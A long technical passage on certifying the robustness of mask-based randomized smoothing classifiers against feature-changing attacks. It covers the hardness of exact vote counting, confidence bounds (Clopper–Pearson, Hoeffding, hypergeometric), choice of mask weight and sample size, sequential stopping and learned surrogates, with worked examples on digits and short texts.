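The result concerns the exact vote share, which a certificate rarely needs. With 100 conditions there are 700 features, and fewer than one mask in 10^38 can be a clique. "No" therefore wins almost unanimously, and a rough estimate of the share is enough to certify it. Precision matters only when the share is very close to the threshold. A method that could always determine whether a share exceeds a given threshold, for any threshold, would be as powerful as exact counting, because it could find the exact number of votes for a digit in 245 tests by halving the range of possible counts each time.

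Nobody has proved that #P problems lack fast methods, and a proof would be a major advance. A fast method for all of them would settle the P versus NP problem, because knowing the number of solutions tells you whether there is one. The closest result so far is Anthropic's November 2026 proof that no polynomial-size procedure using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent, even if it reuses intermediate results. Computational Complexity cautions that ordinary programs may be far more powerful than such procedures. It is still unknown whether they can compute #P functions in polynomial time.

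### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A paper on this subject can no longer make a stronger statement by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the hypothesis was shown to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It holds that every method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI announced a refutation in late October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. Both algorithms take a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Both also count the satisfying assignments, so a counting version of the hypothesis is also false.

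Two statements about cliques rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first was that finding a clique in a graph of d points takes a number of steps exponential in d. The second was that finding a clique of size k takes about d^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so trying every group of k points is essentially the best method. Fortnow notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

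The second statement may be true, but it now lacks support. The first is false. A list of 3-SAT conditions can describe a clique of size k using a number of variables proportional to d. It needs one variable per point, one condition per unjoined pair, and a small adding circuit to check that exactly k points are chosen. The point variables determine the circuit's variables, so the number of satisfying assignments equals the number of cliques. The new algorithms can therefore count the cliques in subexponential time. When masks keep a fixed fraction of the features, this takes fewer steps than there are masks once d is large enough, so the full sum is no longer the best known method in theory for the clique network.

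Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own parameters, that the faster of the algorithm's two versions stops being an exhaustive search only at 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer's memory could hold. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the standard practical solvers for such problems.

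The query bound still holds because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. #P-hardness also still holds, because it concerns polynomial time and the new algorithms are much slower than that. Nor do the algorithms extend to every problem in NP. Computational Complexity gives the travelling salesman problem as an example where they bring no improvement, since translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

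A third kind of result, W[1]-hardness, also stands. It concerns methods whose running time is a fixed power of d multiplied by some function of k, however large. Such a method would make small k manageable at any input length. Finding cliques is W[1]-hard, so it has no such method unless a whole class of other problems does too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that none exists, but the hypothesis has failed, so the question is open. Researchers continue to prove W[1]-hardness results. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) proves one for a problem about simplifying logical formulas. It also justifies a separate running-time bound by showing that any great improvement would give a 3-SAT algorithm faster than the new ones.

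### The true radius needs a second search

Knowing every mask's vote on the clean input would still not give the smoothed classifier's true robust radius, which is the largest number of features that can be changed without ever altering its label. Finding that number exactly means checking every attack. An attack that changes eight pixels in a digit can choose them in C(784,8) ways, or about 3.4 × 10^18. If each pixel has 256 shades, each choice allows 255^8 combinations of new values, for a total of about 6 × 10^37 attacks. For each attack, the classifier must also be rerun on the 38% of masks that leave at least one changed pixel visible.

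The ten-word text is short enough to search every one-word change. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are 10 · 29,999 possible replacements, and each affects nine masks, so the search takes about 2.7 million runs. With two changed words there are 4 × 10^10 possible attacks.

Analysing the weights doesn't solve the problem in general either. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that verifying properties of a single network built from units like those in the clique example is NP-complete. The smoothed classifier adds up such a network's outputs over all the masks.

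One could drop the replacement values from the search and assume that every hit turns against A. That leaves the search for the largest β in Zeng and colleagues' refinement. Word 1 can cost A nine votes and word 5 only four, and pairs differ as well:

| Changed words | Masks that keep at least one | Of these, masks that vote A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 and 5 | 17 | 12 |
| 5 and 6 | 17 | 8 |

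Finding the worst set of words to change is hard even when every vote is known. When each mask keeps two words, the words can be drawn as points, and each mask whose vote is A as a line joining the two words it keeps. Changing r words can then affect all of A's votes exactly when some r points touch every line. Deciding whether such points exist is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

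Δ(r) avoids the search by allowing for 17 lost votes whichever two words change. This is the correct number for words 1 and 2, but more than twice the correct number for words 5 and 6.

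## Estimating the vote shares by sampling masks

A vote share is a proportion, and a random sample can estimate a proportion however large the population is. If one mask is drawn uniformly from all C(d,k), the base classifier answers A on it with probability exactly p_A. Over n independent draws, the number of votes for A therefore behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p_A. The observed proportion has a standard deviation of

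√( p_A · (1 − p_A) / n )

The number of masks doesn't appear in this formula, so with 10,000 draws the standard deviation is at most 0.005 whether there are 15,504 masks or 4 × 10^73. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a single city.

However, a bound on p_A obtained by sampling may be wrong, with a failure probability α that the user sets in advance. The estimate is also less precise than an exact calculation, and its error shrinks only as 1/√n, so one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many draws.

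The computation is feasible but takes a lot of GPU time. For smoothing with Gaussian noise, *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 samples each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or almost two minutes per image.

### The procedure

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the standard procedure for Gaussian noise. Levine and Feizi adopted it for masks and changed only the sampling step and the final condition:

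1. Draw n₀ masks, run the base classifier on each masked copy, and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Draw n new masks and count the votes for A among them, ignoring the first batch.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. Find the largest r for which the lower bound minus Δ(r) is still above 1/2. This is the certified radius.
5. If the lower bound itself is not above 1/2, abstain.

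A mask is drawn by picking one of the d positions at random, then one of the remaining d − 1, and so on until there are k. Every set of k positions is then equally likely. The masks are drawn independently, so the same mask can come up twice, but for the digits the chance of any repeat among 10,000 masks is about 10^−66.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples for the first batch and 100,000 for the second, with α = 0.001. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 and 10,000, with α = 0.05. A small pilot batch followed by a much larger one is still the usual design, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

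The first batch can be small because it only has to find the leading label, and Cohen and colleagues observed that the base classifier tends to give most of its votes to one label. If the first batch picks the wrong label, that label will usually get less than half of the votes in the second batch, and the procedure abstains. A wrong pick may therefore prevent certification, but it doesn't raise the chance of a false certificate above α.

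Trying many values of r in step 4 doesn't raise that chance either, because the certificates for all radii are correct whenever the lower bound is no higher than p_A.

### Why the second batch must be new

The bound in step 3 is valid for a label chosen before the votes are counted. Suppose A and B each have half of the masks. With α = 0.05, the lower bound for either label, if chosen in advance, exceeds 1/2 in about 5% of samples. But the leading label is the one that happened to get more votes in the sample, so its bound exceeds 1/2 in about 10% of samples. With ten labels that each have a share of 0.1, the leader's bound exceeds 0.1 in roughly 40% of samples.

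Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) illustrates it with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump led with 31%. Because he led, the poll more likely than not overstated his support. A second, independent poll would not have this bias.

For masks, reusing the first batch would do less harm than these figures suggest. Certifying a digit against even one changed pixel requires a vote share above 0.557, and two labels cannot both be close to that. The error rate would therefore stay near α, but the simple proof would no longer apply. At Levine and Feizi's settings, the separate batch adds only 1,000 runs to the other 10,000.

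Another valid approach is to use one batch and divide α among the labels. With ten labels, each gets a lower bound that fails with probability at most α/10. All ten bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − α, so the same votes can also be used to pick the leader. If A has 9,800 of 10,000 votes and α is 0.05, dividing α by ten lowers A's bound only from about 0.978 to 0.976.

The size of the second batch must also be fixed in advance. If the bound falls just short of a threshold, drawing more masks and recomputing it raises the probability of a false certificate. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024), the allowed failure probability α has already been used up at that point. The paper's alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α.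 One version recomputes the bound each time the sample doubles and assigns the successive bounds failure probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α.

### Deriving the Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose x of the n masks in the second batch vote A. If the true share were p, the probability of getting at least x votes would be

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n,i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i)

where the sum runs over i from x to n. This probability rises with p. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which it equals α. Any smaller share would produce so many votes with a probability below α, so the bound rules it out.

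To see that the bound fails with probability at most α, let p be the true share. The bound lies above p only if the count is so high that a true share of p would give at least that many votes with probability less than α. Let x* be the smallest such count. The bound then fails exactly when the sample contains x* or more votes for A, and by the choice of x* this happens with probability less than α. If no count is high enough, the bound cannot fail. The argument holds for every p and n without approximating the binomial distribution by a bell curve.

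In practice, software computes the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (short fingerprints used to match images), uses the α-quantile of the distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, or zero if x is zero.

If all n masks vote A, only the last term of the sum remains. The equation becomes p^n = α, so the bound is

α^(1/n)

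With α = 0.05 and 10,000 unanimous votes, the bound is 0.9997. It stays below 1 because the sample may have missed a few masks that produce a different vote. For n unanimous votes, it falls short of 1 by about ln(1/α)/n, or about 3/n for α = 0.05.

This gap matters more for Gaussian noise, where the certified radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of four standard deviations of the noise would take about 100,000 unanimous samples at α = 0.001. For digits with 45 kept pixels, a unanimous vote of 151 masks at α = 0.05 is enough for the limit of eleven pixels.

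The bound is somewhat cautious. Its true failure rate is below α for most shares, because a sample of n masks has only n + 1 possible counts and so gives only n + 1 possible bounds. If p_A is above α^(1/n), the failure rate is zero. Voráček removes the excess caution by drawing a random number that places the bound between its value for x votes and its value for x + 1. The failure rate is then exactly α, and he proves that no other valid bound does better. The improvement is largest when the votes are nearly unanimous. It seldom changes a certificate for masks, because the radius changes only when the bound crosses one of a few thresholds.

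### A digit with 9,800 votes out of 10,000

For example, suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, each mask keeps 45 of them, and α = 0.05. The first batch of 1,000 masks gives the label "3". In the second batch, the classifier predicts "3" for 9,800 of 10,000 masks, an observed share of 0.98.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.9775. As a rough check, if the true share were 0.9775, other labels would get 225 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. They got 200 in the sample, about 1.7 standard deviations below that average, and a count that low or lower would occur about 5% of the time.

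The majority condition then gives

- for r = 10: 0.9775 − 0.4482 = 0.5293, which is above 1/2
- for r = 11: 0.9775 − 0.4803 = 0.4972, which is below 1/2

The certified radius is ten pixels. Sampling error does not reduce the radius in this case, because even if the share were known to be exactly 0.98, changing eleven pixels could lower it to 0.4997. Certifying eleven pixels would take at least 9,827 votes.

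### Hoeffding's inequality on the same counts

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that needs no special software. The observed proportion exceeds the true one by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives the lower bound

x/n − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, it subtracts 0.0122 from the observed share, whatever that share is. For the digit, the two bounds compare as follows:

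| Votes for A out of 10,000 | Clopper–Pearson | Radius | Hoeffding | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 11 | 0.9878 | 11 |
| 9,800 | 0.9775 | 10 | 0.9678 | 10 |
| 9,550 | 0.9514 | 10 | 0.9428 | 9 |
| 5,500 | 0.5418 | 0 | 0.5378 | 0 |

Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, a true share of 1/2, where the observed proportion varies most. At a share of 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.0014 instead of 0.005, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter because it accounts for this smaller variation. For a unanimous vote, it subtracts 0.0003 from the observed share, a fortieth of what Hoeffding's bound subtracts.

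With 9,800 votes, both bounds certify ten pixels. The choice of bound matters when the count is near a threshold. Certifying ten pixels takes 9,520 votes with Clopper–Pearson and 9,605 with Hoeffding. Neither bound requires further runs of the base classifier, so there is little reason to use the weaker Hoeffding bound for a certificate.

### What the failure probability covers

α describes the procedure before it draws any masks. Once the bound has come out at 0.9775, the true share is either above it or not, and, as Voráček points out, a confidence bound guarantees nothing about an individual result after the fact. In the long run, at most a fraction α of such bounds lie above the true share.

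Papers usually report the proportion of test images that get the right label and a certificate of at least r. Some of these certificates may be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the true proportion. If Y of m images receive such a certificate, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true proportion is at least

1/(1 − α) · [ Y/m − α − √( 2α(1 − α) · ln(1/δ) / m ) − ln(1/δ)/(3m) ]

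If 60% of 10,000 images receive a certificate and δ is 0.001, the true proportion is at least 57.0% for α = 0.05 and at least 59.8% for α = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001 and found the correction negligible on 500 ImageNet images. The formula assumes that each image gets its own random masks, which makes the errors independent.

### Certification and prediction are separate

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which no one can run on a digit image. To classify an input, the deployed system also samples masks, so its answer may differ from the ideal classifier's.

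For this step, Levine and Feizi use the prediction test by Cohen and colleagues. The system draws n masks and counts the votes n_A for the most common label, A, and n_B for the second most common, B. It then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each of these n_A + n_B votes were equally likely to go to A or B. If the p-value is at most α, the system returns A. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a label other than the ideal classifier's is at most α.

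The test uses the same votes to pick the leader and to check its lead, so it counts uneven splits in both directions. Hung and Fithian proved that this correction is enough for any number of labels, and that only the winner and the runner-up need to be compared. In the Iowa poll, Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. If the two were tied, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur with probability 0.006, so Trump's lead was significant despite the many other candidates in the poll.

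The correction can change the result for the ten-word text. Suppose 30 random masks give 20 votes to A and 10 to B, the same proportions as the full set of 45. If A had been chosen beforehand, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its vote share would be 0.501, just enough to establish a majority at α = 0.05. The prediction test gives a p-value of 0.099, so it abstains. With 21 votes for A, it would return A. Hung and Fithian note that the p-value threshold can be somewhat higher than α. With two labels, it can be doubled to 0.10, so 20 votes are enough.

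Prediction takes much less computation than certification because it only has to identify the class with the most votes. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong, so accuracy was only four points lower than at 10,000 samples (65% versus 69%). On digits with 45 kept pixels, Levine and Feizi's classifier abstained on 0.45% of images with 10,000 masks and α = 0.05.

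An attacker can make abstention far more common without violating the certificate. For the digit with 9,800 votes, ten changed pixels might reduce the vote share of "3" to 0.529. The ideal classifier still returns "3", as certified. At α = 0.05, a deployed classifier that draws 10,000 masks would also return "3" almost every time. But if it draws only 100 masks, it needs 61 votes to return "3" and gets 53 on average, so it would abstain more than nine times out of ten. In their attack experiments on digits, Levine and Feizi counted a forced abstention as a success for the attacker.

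If the certificate and the prediction each have a failure probability of at most α = 0.05, there is at most a 10% chance that the certificate is false or that the system returns a label other than the ideal classifier's. The prediction guarantee also requires the system to draw its masks independently of the input, because an attacker who knew the 100 masks in advance could target the pixels that appear in the most masks.

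### Drawing distinct masks when there are few

With only 45 masks, ten independent draws contain at least one repeat about two-thirds of the time. A deterministic base classifier gives the same answer for a repeated mask, so evaluating it again is wasted effort. Drawing distinct masks avoids repeats, and each evaluation reduces the number of unknown votes.

The count then follows the hypergeometric distribution. Let N = C(d,k) be the number of masks, of which M vote A. The probability that n distinct masks contain exactly x votes for A is

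P(X = x) = C(M,x) · C(N − M, n − x) / C(N,n)

The lower bound follows the same logic as Clopper–Pearson. It is M/N, where M is the smallest whole number for which P(X ≥ x) is greater than α. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, trace this construction to papers from 1973 and 1987. They also give a fast method for computing the shortest two-sided intervals, but a certificate under the majority condition needs only the lower bound.

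For the ten-word text, suppose that two-thirds of the sampled masks vote A. At α = 0.05 the lower bounds are:

| Masks drawn | Votes for A | Bound with repeats allowed | Bound with distinct masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0.423 | 21/45 = 0.467 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.501 | 26/45 = 0.578 |
| 45 | 30 | 0.534 | 30/45 = 0.667 |

In the last row, the distinct masks include every possible mask, so the bound equals the exact share and cannot be wrong. Forty-five draws with repeats would miss many masks, and the bound would have to allow for the missing ones. The first batch must still be drawn separately, and its masks returned to the pool before the second batch.

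Hoeffding's inequality also holds for distinct masks, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, but its original form gives no tighter bound for them. Serfling's refinement, which *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) develops further, multiplies the amount subtracted by √(1 − (n − 1)/N). For 30 of the 45 masks, this reduces the amount from 0.223 to 0.133 and gives a bound of 0.533. When all 45 masks have voted and the vote shares are known exactly, it still subtracts 0.027, whereas the hypergeometric bound subtracts nothing.

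For the digit, 10,000 masks are such a tiny fraction of 4 × 10^73 that the binomial and hypergeometric bounds agree to more than 60 decimal places. The choice between them matters only when the sample is a large fraction of all the masks. For the 20-word text, which has 15,504 masks, drawing 10,000 distinct masks instead of allowing repeats reduces the standard deviation of the estimated share by about 40%. Running the other 5,504 would give the exact share.

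## Choosing the mask weight and the number of samples

Setting up a smoothed classifier requires choosing the mask weight k and the number of masks n to draw for each input. The mask weight usually matters more because it determines how much of the input the base classifier receives and how large Δ(r) is, and so the largest radius that any vote can certify. The number of masks only determines how close the sampled certificate comes to the one the true vote share would give. For handwritten digits, a few hundred masks are often enough to reach that certificate.

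### What a larger mask weight gains and costs

A mask that keeps more features usually gives the base classifier a better chance of answering correctly, which raises the right label's vote share. It also gives each changed feature more chances to appear, which raises Δ(r). The ten-word text shows both effects if the base classifier follows the same rule at every mask weight, voting A whenever it sees at least one of words 1 to 4:

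| Words kept | Masks | Votes for A | Share of A | Δ(1) | Share left after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.1 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 0.833 | 0.3 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 210 | 195 | 0.929 | 0.4 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 252 | 246 | 0.976 | 0.5 | 0.476 |

For the same text and rule, label B wins when the mask keeps one word. When it keeps two, A wins but has no certificate. When it keeps three or four, A still has more than half of the votes whichever word the attacker replaces, so the certified radius is one. When it keeps five, A has almost every vote, but the certificate fails again.

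Each extra word kept raises Δ(1) by 0.1, while the gain in A's share shrinks from 0.267 to 0.167, 0.095 and 0.048. The best mask weight is where the gain falls below the increase in Δ. This increase is greater for larger attacks, because Δ(r) at first grows about r times as fast as Δ(1). A defender who wants to certify larger attacks should therefore keep fewer features.

### Levine and Feizi's measurements

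Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off in 2019 by training a separate network for each mask weight. They drew 1,000 masks to pick the label and 10,000 to bound its share, with α = 0.05. The table gives some of their results on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The ceiling follows from the formula for Δ(r), as does the last column, which gives the range containing the lower bound on the right label's share for the median digit.

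| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median radius | Ceiling | Right label's share, median digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 | below 0.50 |
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 | 0.50–0.51 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 | 0.57–0.60 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 | 0.74–0.77 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 | 0.88–0.91 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 | 0.93–0.97 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 | 0.92–0.995 |

The median radius peaks at eight pixels, for masks that keep 40 or 45 pixels. With fewer than 40, the votes are too divided. At 20, the smoothed classifier is right on 90% of digits, but often by a narrow margin, so the median radius is only three out of a possible 26. With more than 45, the votes are nearly unanimous and the ceiling limits the radius. Accuracy keeps rising as masks keep more pixels, so the most accurate of these classifiers is not the most robust. Levine and Feizi chose 45 over 40 because it gave slightly better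 accuracy (96.7% against 96.3%).

On CIFAR-10, the median radius peaks at seven pixels, when 50 or 75 of the 1,024 pixels are kept. Accuracy is 74.2% with 50 kept pixels and 78.3% with 75, compared with 93.0% for the same kind of network without smoothing. With 100, 125 and 150 kept pixels, the median radii are six, five and four, the largest possible at those mask weights. At least half of the images therefore reach the maximum, so neither a better network nor more samples could raise the median.

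Part of the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. With 75 kept pixels, the base classifier was right on 99.3% of masked training images but only 74.1% of masked test images. Levine and Feizi were surprised that a network could memorize its training images from masked copies alone. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised accuracy on masked test images by about one percentage point.

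On 400 ImageNet images, a mask weight of 500 kept pixels gave a median radius of 0 and an accuracy of 52.8%. Keeping 1,000 pixels gave a median radius of 16 and an accuracy of 61.0%, and keeping 2,000 gave 11 and 62.5%. An unsmoothed network reaches an accuracy of about 76%.

### Choosing k for a particular attack size

The ImageNet medians are a poor guide to the choice of k because they count misclassified images as failures. With 500 kept pixels, accuracy is 53%, so the median falls among the weakest of the correctly classified images and is zero. Yet half of the images with a certificate have a radius of 63 or more, which means about a quarter of all images are certified against 63 changed pixels. With 1,000 kept pixels, the largest radius that can be certified is 34, so no image can be certified against 63 changed pixels.

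It makes more sense to start from the attack size r that the system has to withstand. The requirement Δ(r) < 1/2 then sets an upper limit on k, which is 64 for an attack on eight pixels of an MNIST digit. The best k within this limit is the one for which the largest fraction of validation images have a right-label share above 1/2 + Δ(r). The defender should report results on different images. Levine and Feizi chose k = 45 from results on the MNIST test set, which can make a reported figure slightly too favourable but doesn't invalidate any individual certificate. Training one model on varying numbers of kept features, as Cheng and colleagues do for prompts, makes it possible to compare values of k without a new training run for each.

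The system can choose the mask weight k based on the length of a text, because replacing words doesn't change the length. It must not choose k based on the words themselves, because an attacker could then change k by replacing words, and the proof only compares votes taken with the same k before and after an attack.

If texts vary in length, it also matters whether the masks keep a fixed fraction of the words or a fixed number. If they keep a tenth, the ceiling is six changed words for texts of both 100 and 1,000 words. If they always keep ten words, the ceiling rises from six for the shorter text to 66 for the longer one, but ten words may not be enough to recognize what the longer text is about.

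### Newer evidence from text and larger models

Language models can work well with many words hidden. In search ranking, Liu and colleagues found that masking lowered two standard measures of ranking quality by only 1% to 2% on the MS MARCO collection of web passages. Masking also cut the success rate of a word-substitution attack from 57.4% to 16.7%.

However, their certified figures can't be used to choose a mask weight. They report certificates for over 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the words. The printed bound on how far an attack can raise a document's score multiplies Δ by 1/C(T,k), where T is the number of words and k is the number kept, and the proof doesn't justify that factor. For a passage of 58 words, the average in their data, with six words kept and 17 changed, Δ is 0.89. With the extra factor, the bound allows a rise of about 2 × 10^−8,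 so almost any lead in score would be certified.

The recent evidence on larger image models comes from Gaussian noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* compares a ResNet-50 with a pipeline that removes the noise and then classifies the image with a large vision transformer. With full sampling at the same noise level, 64.9% of the ResNet's ImageNet predictions were certified at a radius of 0.25, compared with 79.0% of the transformer's. At a radius of 0.75, the figures were 45.5% and 59.8%. If larger models have a similar advantage when pixels are hidden, they should need fewer visible pixels to reach a given vote share. The best mask weight would then be lower than in 2019, and the certified radii larger. Levine and Feizi's values of k are therefore starting points for a search, and a defender with a stronger model should try smaller values.

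### How many masks a certificate needs

The certified radius is a whole number with a ceiling, so extra samples soon stop helping. If all n masks vote for A, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on A's share is α^(1/n). Certifying r changed pixels requires this to exceed 1/2 + Δ(r), so n must be greater than

ln(1/α) / ln( 1 / (1/2 + Δ(r)) )

For digits with 45 kept pixels, this gives:

| Certified radius | Unanimous masks needed, α = 0.05 | α = 0.001 |
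|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 21 |
| 8 | 24 | 54 |
| 9 | 34 | 78 |
| 10 | 57 | 130 |
| 11 | 151 | 348 |
| 12 | impossible | impossible |

At α = 0.05, if the classifier predicts the same class under every sampled mask, 10 masks are enough to certify four pixels, 100 certify ten, and 151 reach the ceiling. In a sample of 10,000, the other 9,849 masks therefore don't increase the number of certified pixels. On ImageNet with 1,000 kept pixels, about 700 masks with unanimous predictions are enough to reach the ceiling of 34.

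Votes are rarely unanimous, but a small sample is often enough. If a digit's correct label gets 98% of the sampled votes, a sample of 100 certifies nine pixels and a sample of 1,000 certifies ten, as many as the sample of 10,000 in the earlier example.

For a fair comparison with Lee and colleagues, Levine and Feizi repeated their certification on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 masks and α = 0.001, and the median did not change on either dataset. For an observed share of 0.9, the bound lies about 0.005 below it with 10,000 masks at α = 0.05, and about 0.003 below it with 100,000 masks at α = 0.001. This difference of 0.002 is small compared with the 0.036 between the thresholds for eight and nine pixels, which explains why the medians stayed the same.

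With Gaussian noise, the certified radius has no upper limit, and drawing more samples can keep increasing it. At α = 0.001 and noise level σ, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.5σ with 100 samples, 2.5σ with 1,000, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. The custom of drawing 100,000 samples comes from that setting, and there is much less reason for it with masks.

### Vote shares close to a threshold

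The exception is an input whose vote share lies just above one of the thresholds. Let t be the threshold and g the gap between it and the true share. To have a 95% chance of certifying at α = 0.05, the sample needs roughly

n ≈ 10.8 · t(1 − t) / g²

masks. The factor 10.8 is (1.645 + 1.645)², one 1.645 for each 5% risk. For eight pixels, t is 0.878. A gap of 0.02 then takes about 2,900 masks, a gap of 0.01 about 12,000 and a gap of 0.001 about 1.2 million. Each halving of the gap quadruples the cost.

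Voráček measured the same growth on 500 CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, sampling until the confidence interval for the share was narrow enough. One of his methods needed an average of 20,918 samples to reach a width of 0.03, 47,215 for 0.02 and 199,771 for 0.01.

A large fixed sample is therefore larger than most inputs need and still too small for a few. Since the gap is unknown in advance, it is more efficient to decide when to stop sampling based on the votes so far.

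### Stopping as soon as the votes suffice

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the computation needed for sampling. None of the tests described below used fixed-weight masks, but some of the methods can be used with them unchanged. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* timed five procedures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. The table shows the time per image and the proportion of images certified with the right label at a radius of 0.25. Only the networks in the first four rows were trained on noisy images.

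| Procedure | CIFAR-10 time | Certified | ImageNet time | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 9.8 s | 51.8% | 123.5 s | 52.7% |
| Input-specific sample sizes | 6.6 s | 49.9% | 109.9 s | 48.7% |
| Sequential stopping | 1.2 s | 51.2% | 24.9 s | 53.0% |
| Learned surrogate | 0.4 s | 59.3% | 6.2 s | 53.9% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 0.7 s | 83.4% | 10.8 s | 62.5% |

Sequential stopping saves most of the time and keeps the full guarantee. It uses a confidence sequence, so the system may look at the result after every vote. Voráček's most economical version rests on a betting argument. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if A's share were exactly t. The gambler puts a fraction q of the stake on A and the rest against it, where

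q = (votes for A so far + 1/2) / (votes so far + 1)

A vote for A multiplies the stake by q/t, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − t). If t is the true share, the odds are fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). Once the stake reaches 1/α, the system can rule out t and use the votes to determine whether the true share is higher or lower.

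For a digit, 42 unanimous votes are enough to show at α = 0.05 that the label's share of the votes is above the eight-pixel threshold. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 24, so being able to stop at any time requires 18 more masks here. If the right label has 98% of the votes, the test takes about 80 masks for eight pixels and about 500 for ten. For eleven pixels it would take about four million, because 0.98 is only 0.0003 below the eleven-pixel threshold. In practice, the system would limit the number of masks and report ten pixels.

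On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, Voráček's method needed an average of 531, 2,169 and 2,130 samples to decide whether an image was robust at radii of 0.5, 1.25 and 2. An earlier scheme needed 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623. It tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples in turn and divides α equally among the four attempts.

The method applies directly to masks, since it assumes only that the votes are independent draws with a fixed probability of A. It is also simpler with masks, because the system can stop as soon as the confidence interval lies between two neighbouring thresholds. Further votes would not then be expected to change the radius.

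Input-specific sample sizes are a cruder form of the same idea. A small pilot sample gives a rough estimate of the share, and a precomputed table gives the number of further samples that should keep the loss of radius within a chosen limit. The final bound is as reliable as before if it uses only the new samples. Voráček points out that the limit on the lost radius is heuristic, whereas a confidence sequence can guarantee it. The savings are also smaller. *RRISE* reports that this approach used 5,883 of a possible 10,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, with an allowed loss of 1%.

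For masks, the table would list the distance to the nearest threshold instead of a percentage of the radius. A pilot share of 0.97 for a digit lies well between the thresholds for ten and eleven pixels (0.948 and 0.980), so about a thousand masks should be enough.

### Learned surrogates

A surrogate is a second network that takes the unaltered input and predicts the outcome of the vote. It replaces thousands of runs with one, but training it requires first running the full vote on a large set of inputs.

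Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 vote counts from 100,000 noisy copies per image. Producing the counts took 180 to 190 hours, and training took at most 70 minutes. The system still draws 100 noisy copies to choose the label, then uses the predicted count in the usual formula for the lower bound. The abstract reports a speed-up of nearly 600 times, but the text reports a reduction of about 600%. The timings in the table above give a speed-up of about 25 times on CIFAR-10.

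The formula assumes that the count comes from a random sample, but the surrogate predicts the count. As Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge, the surrogate can overestimate the radius and so produce a false certificate. The results in the table suggest that this happens often. The surrogate certified 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51.8% for sampling. With 100,000 samples, the bound is within 0.005 of the observed share, so no valid method could certify many more images using the same votes.

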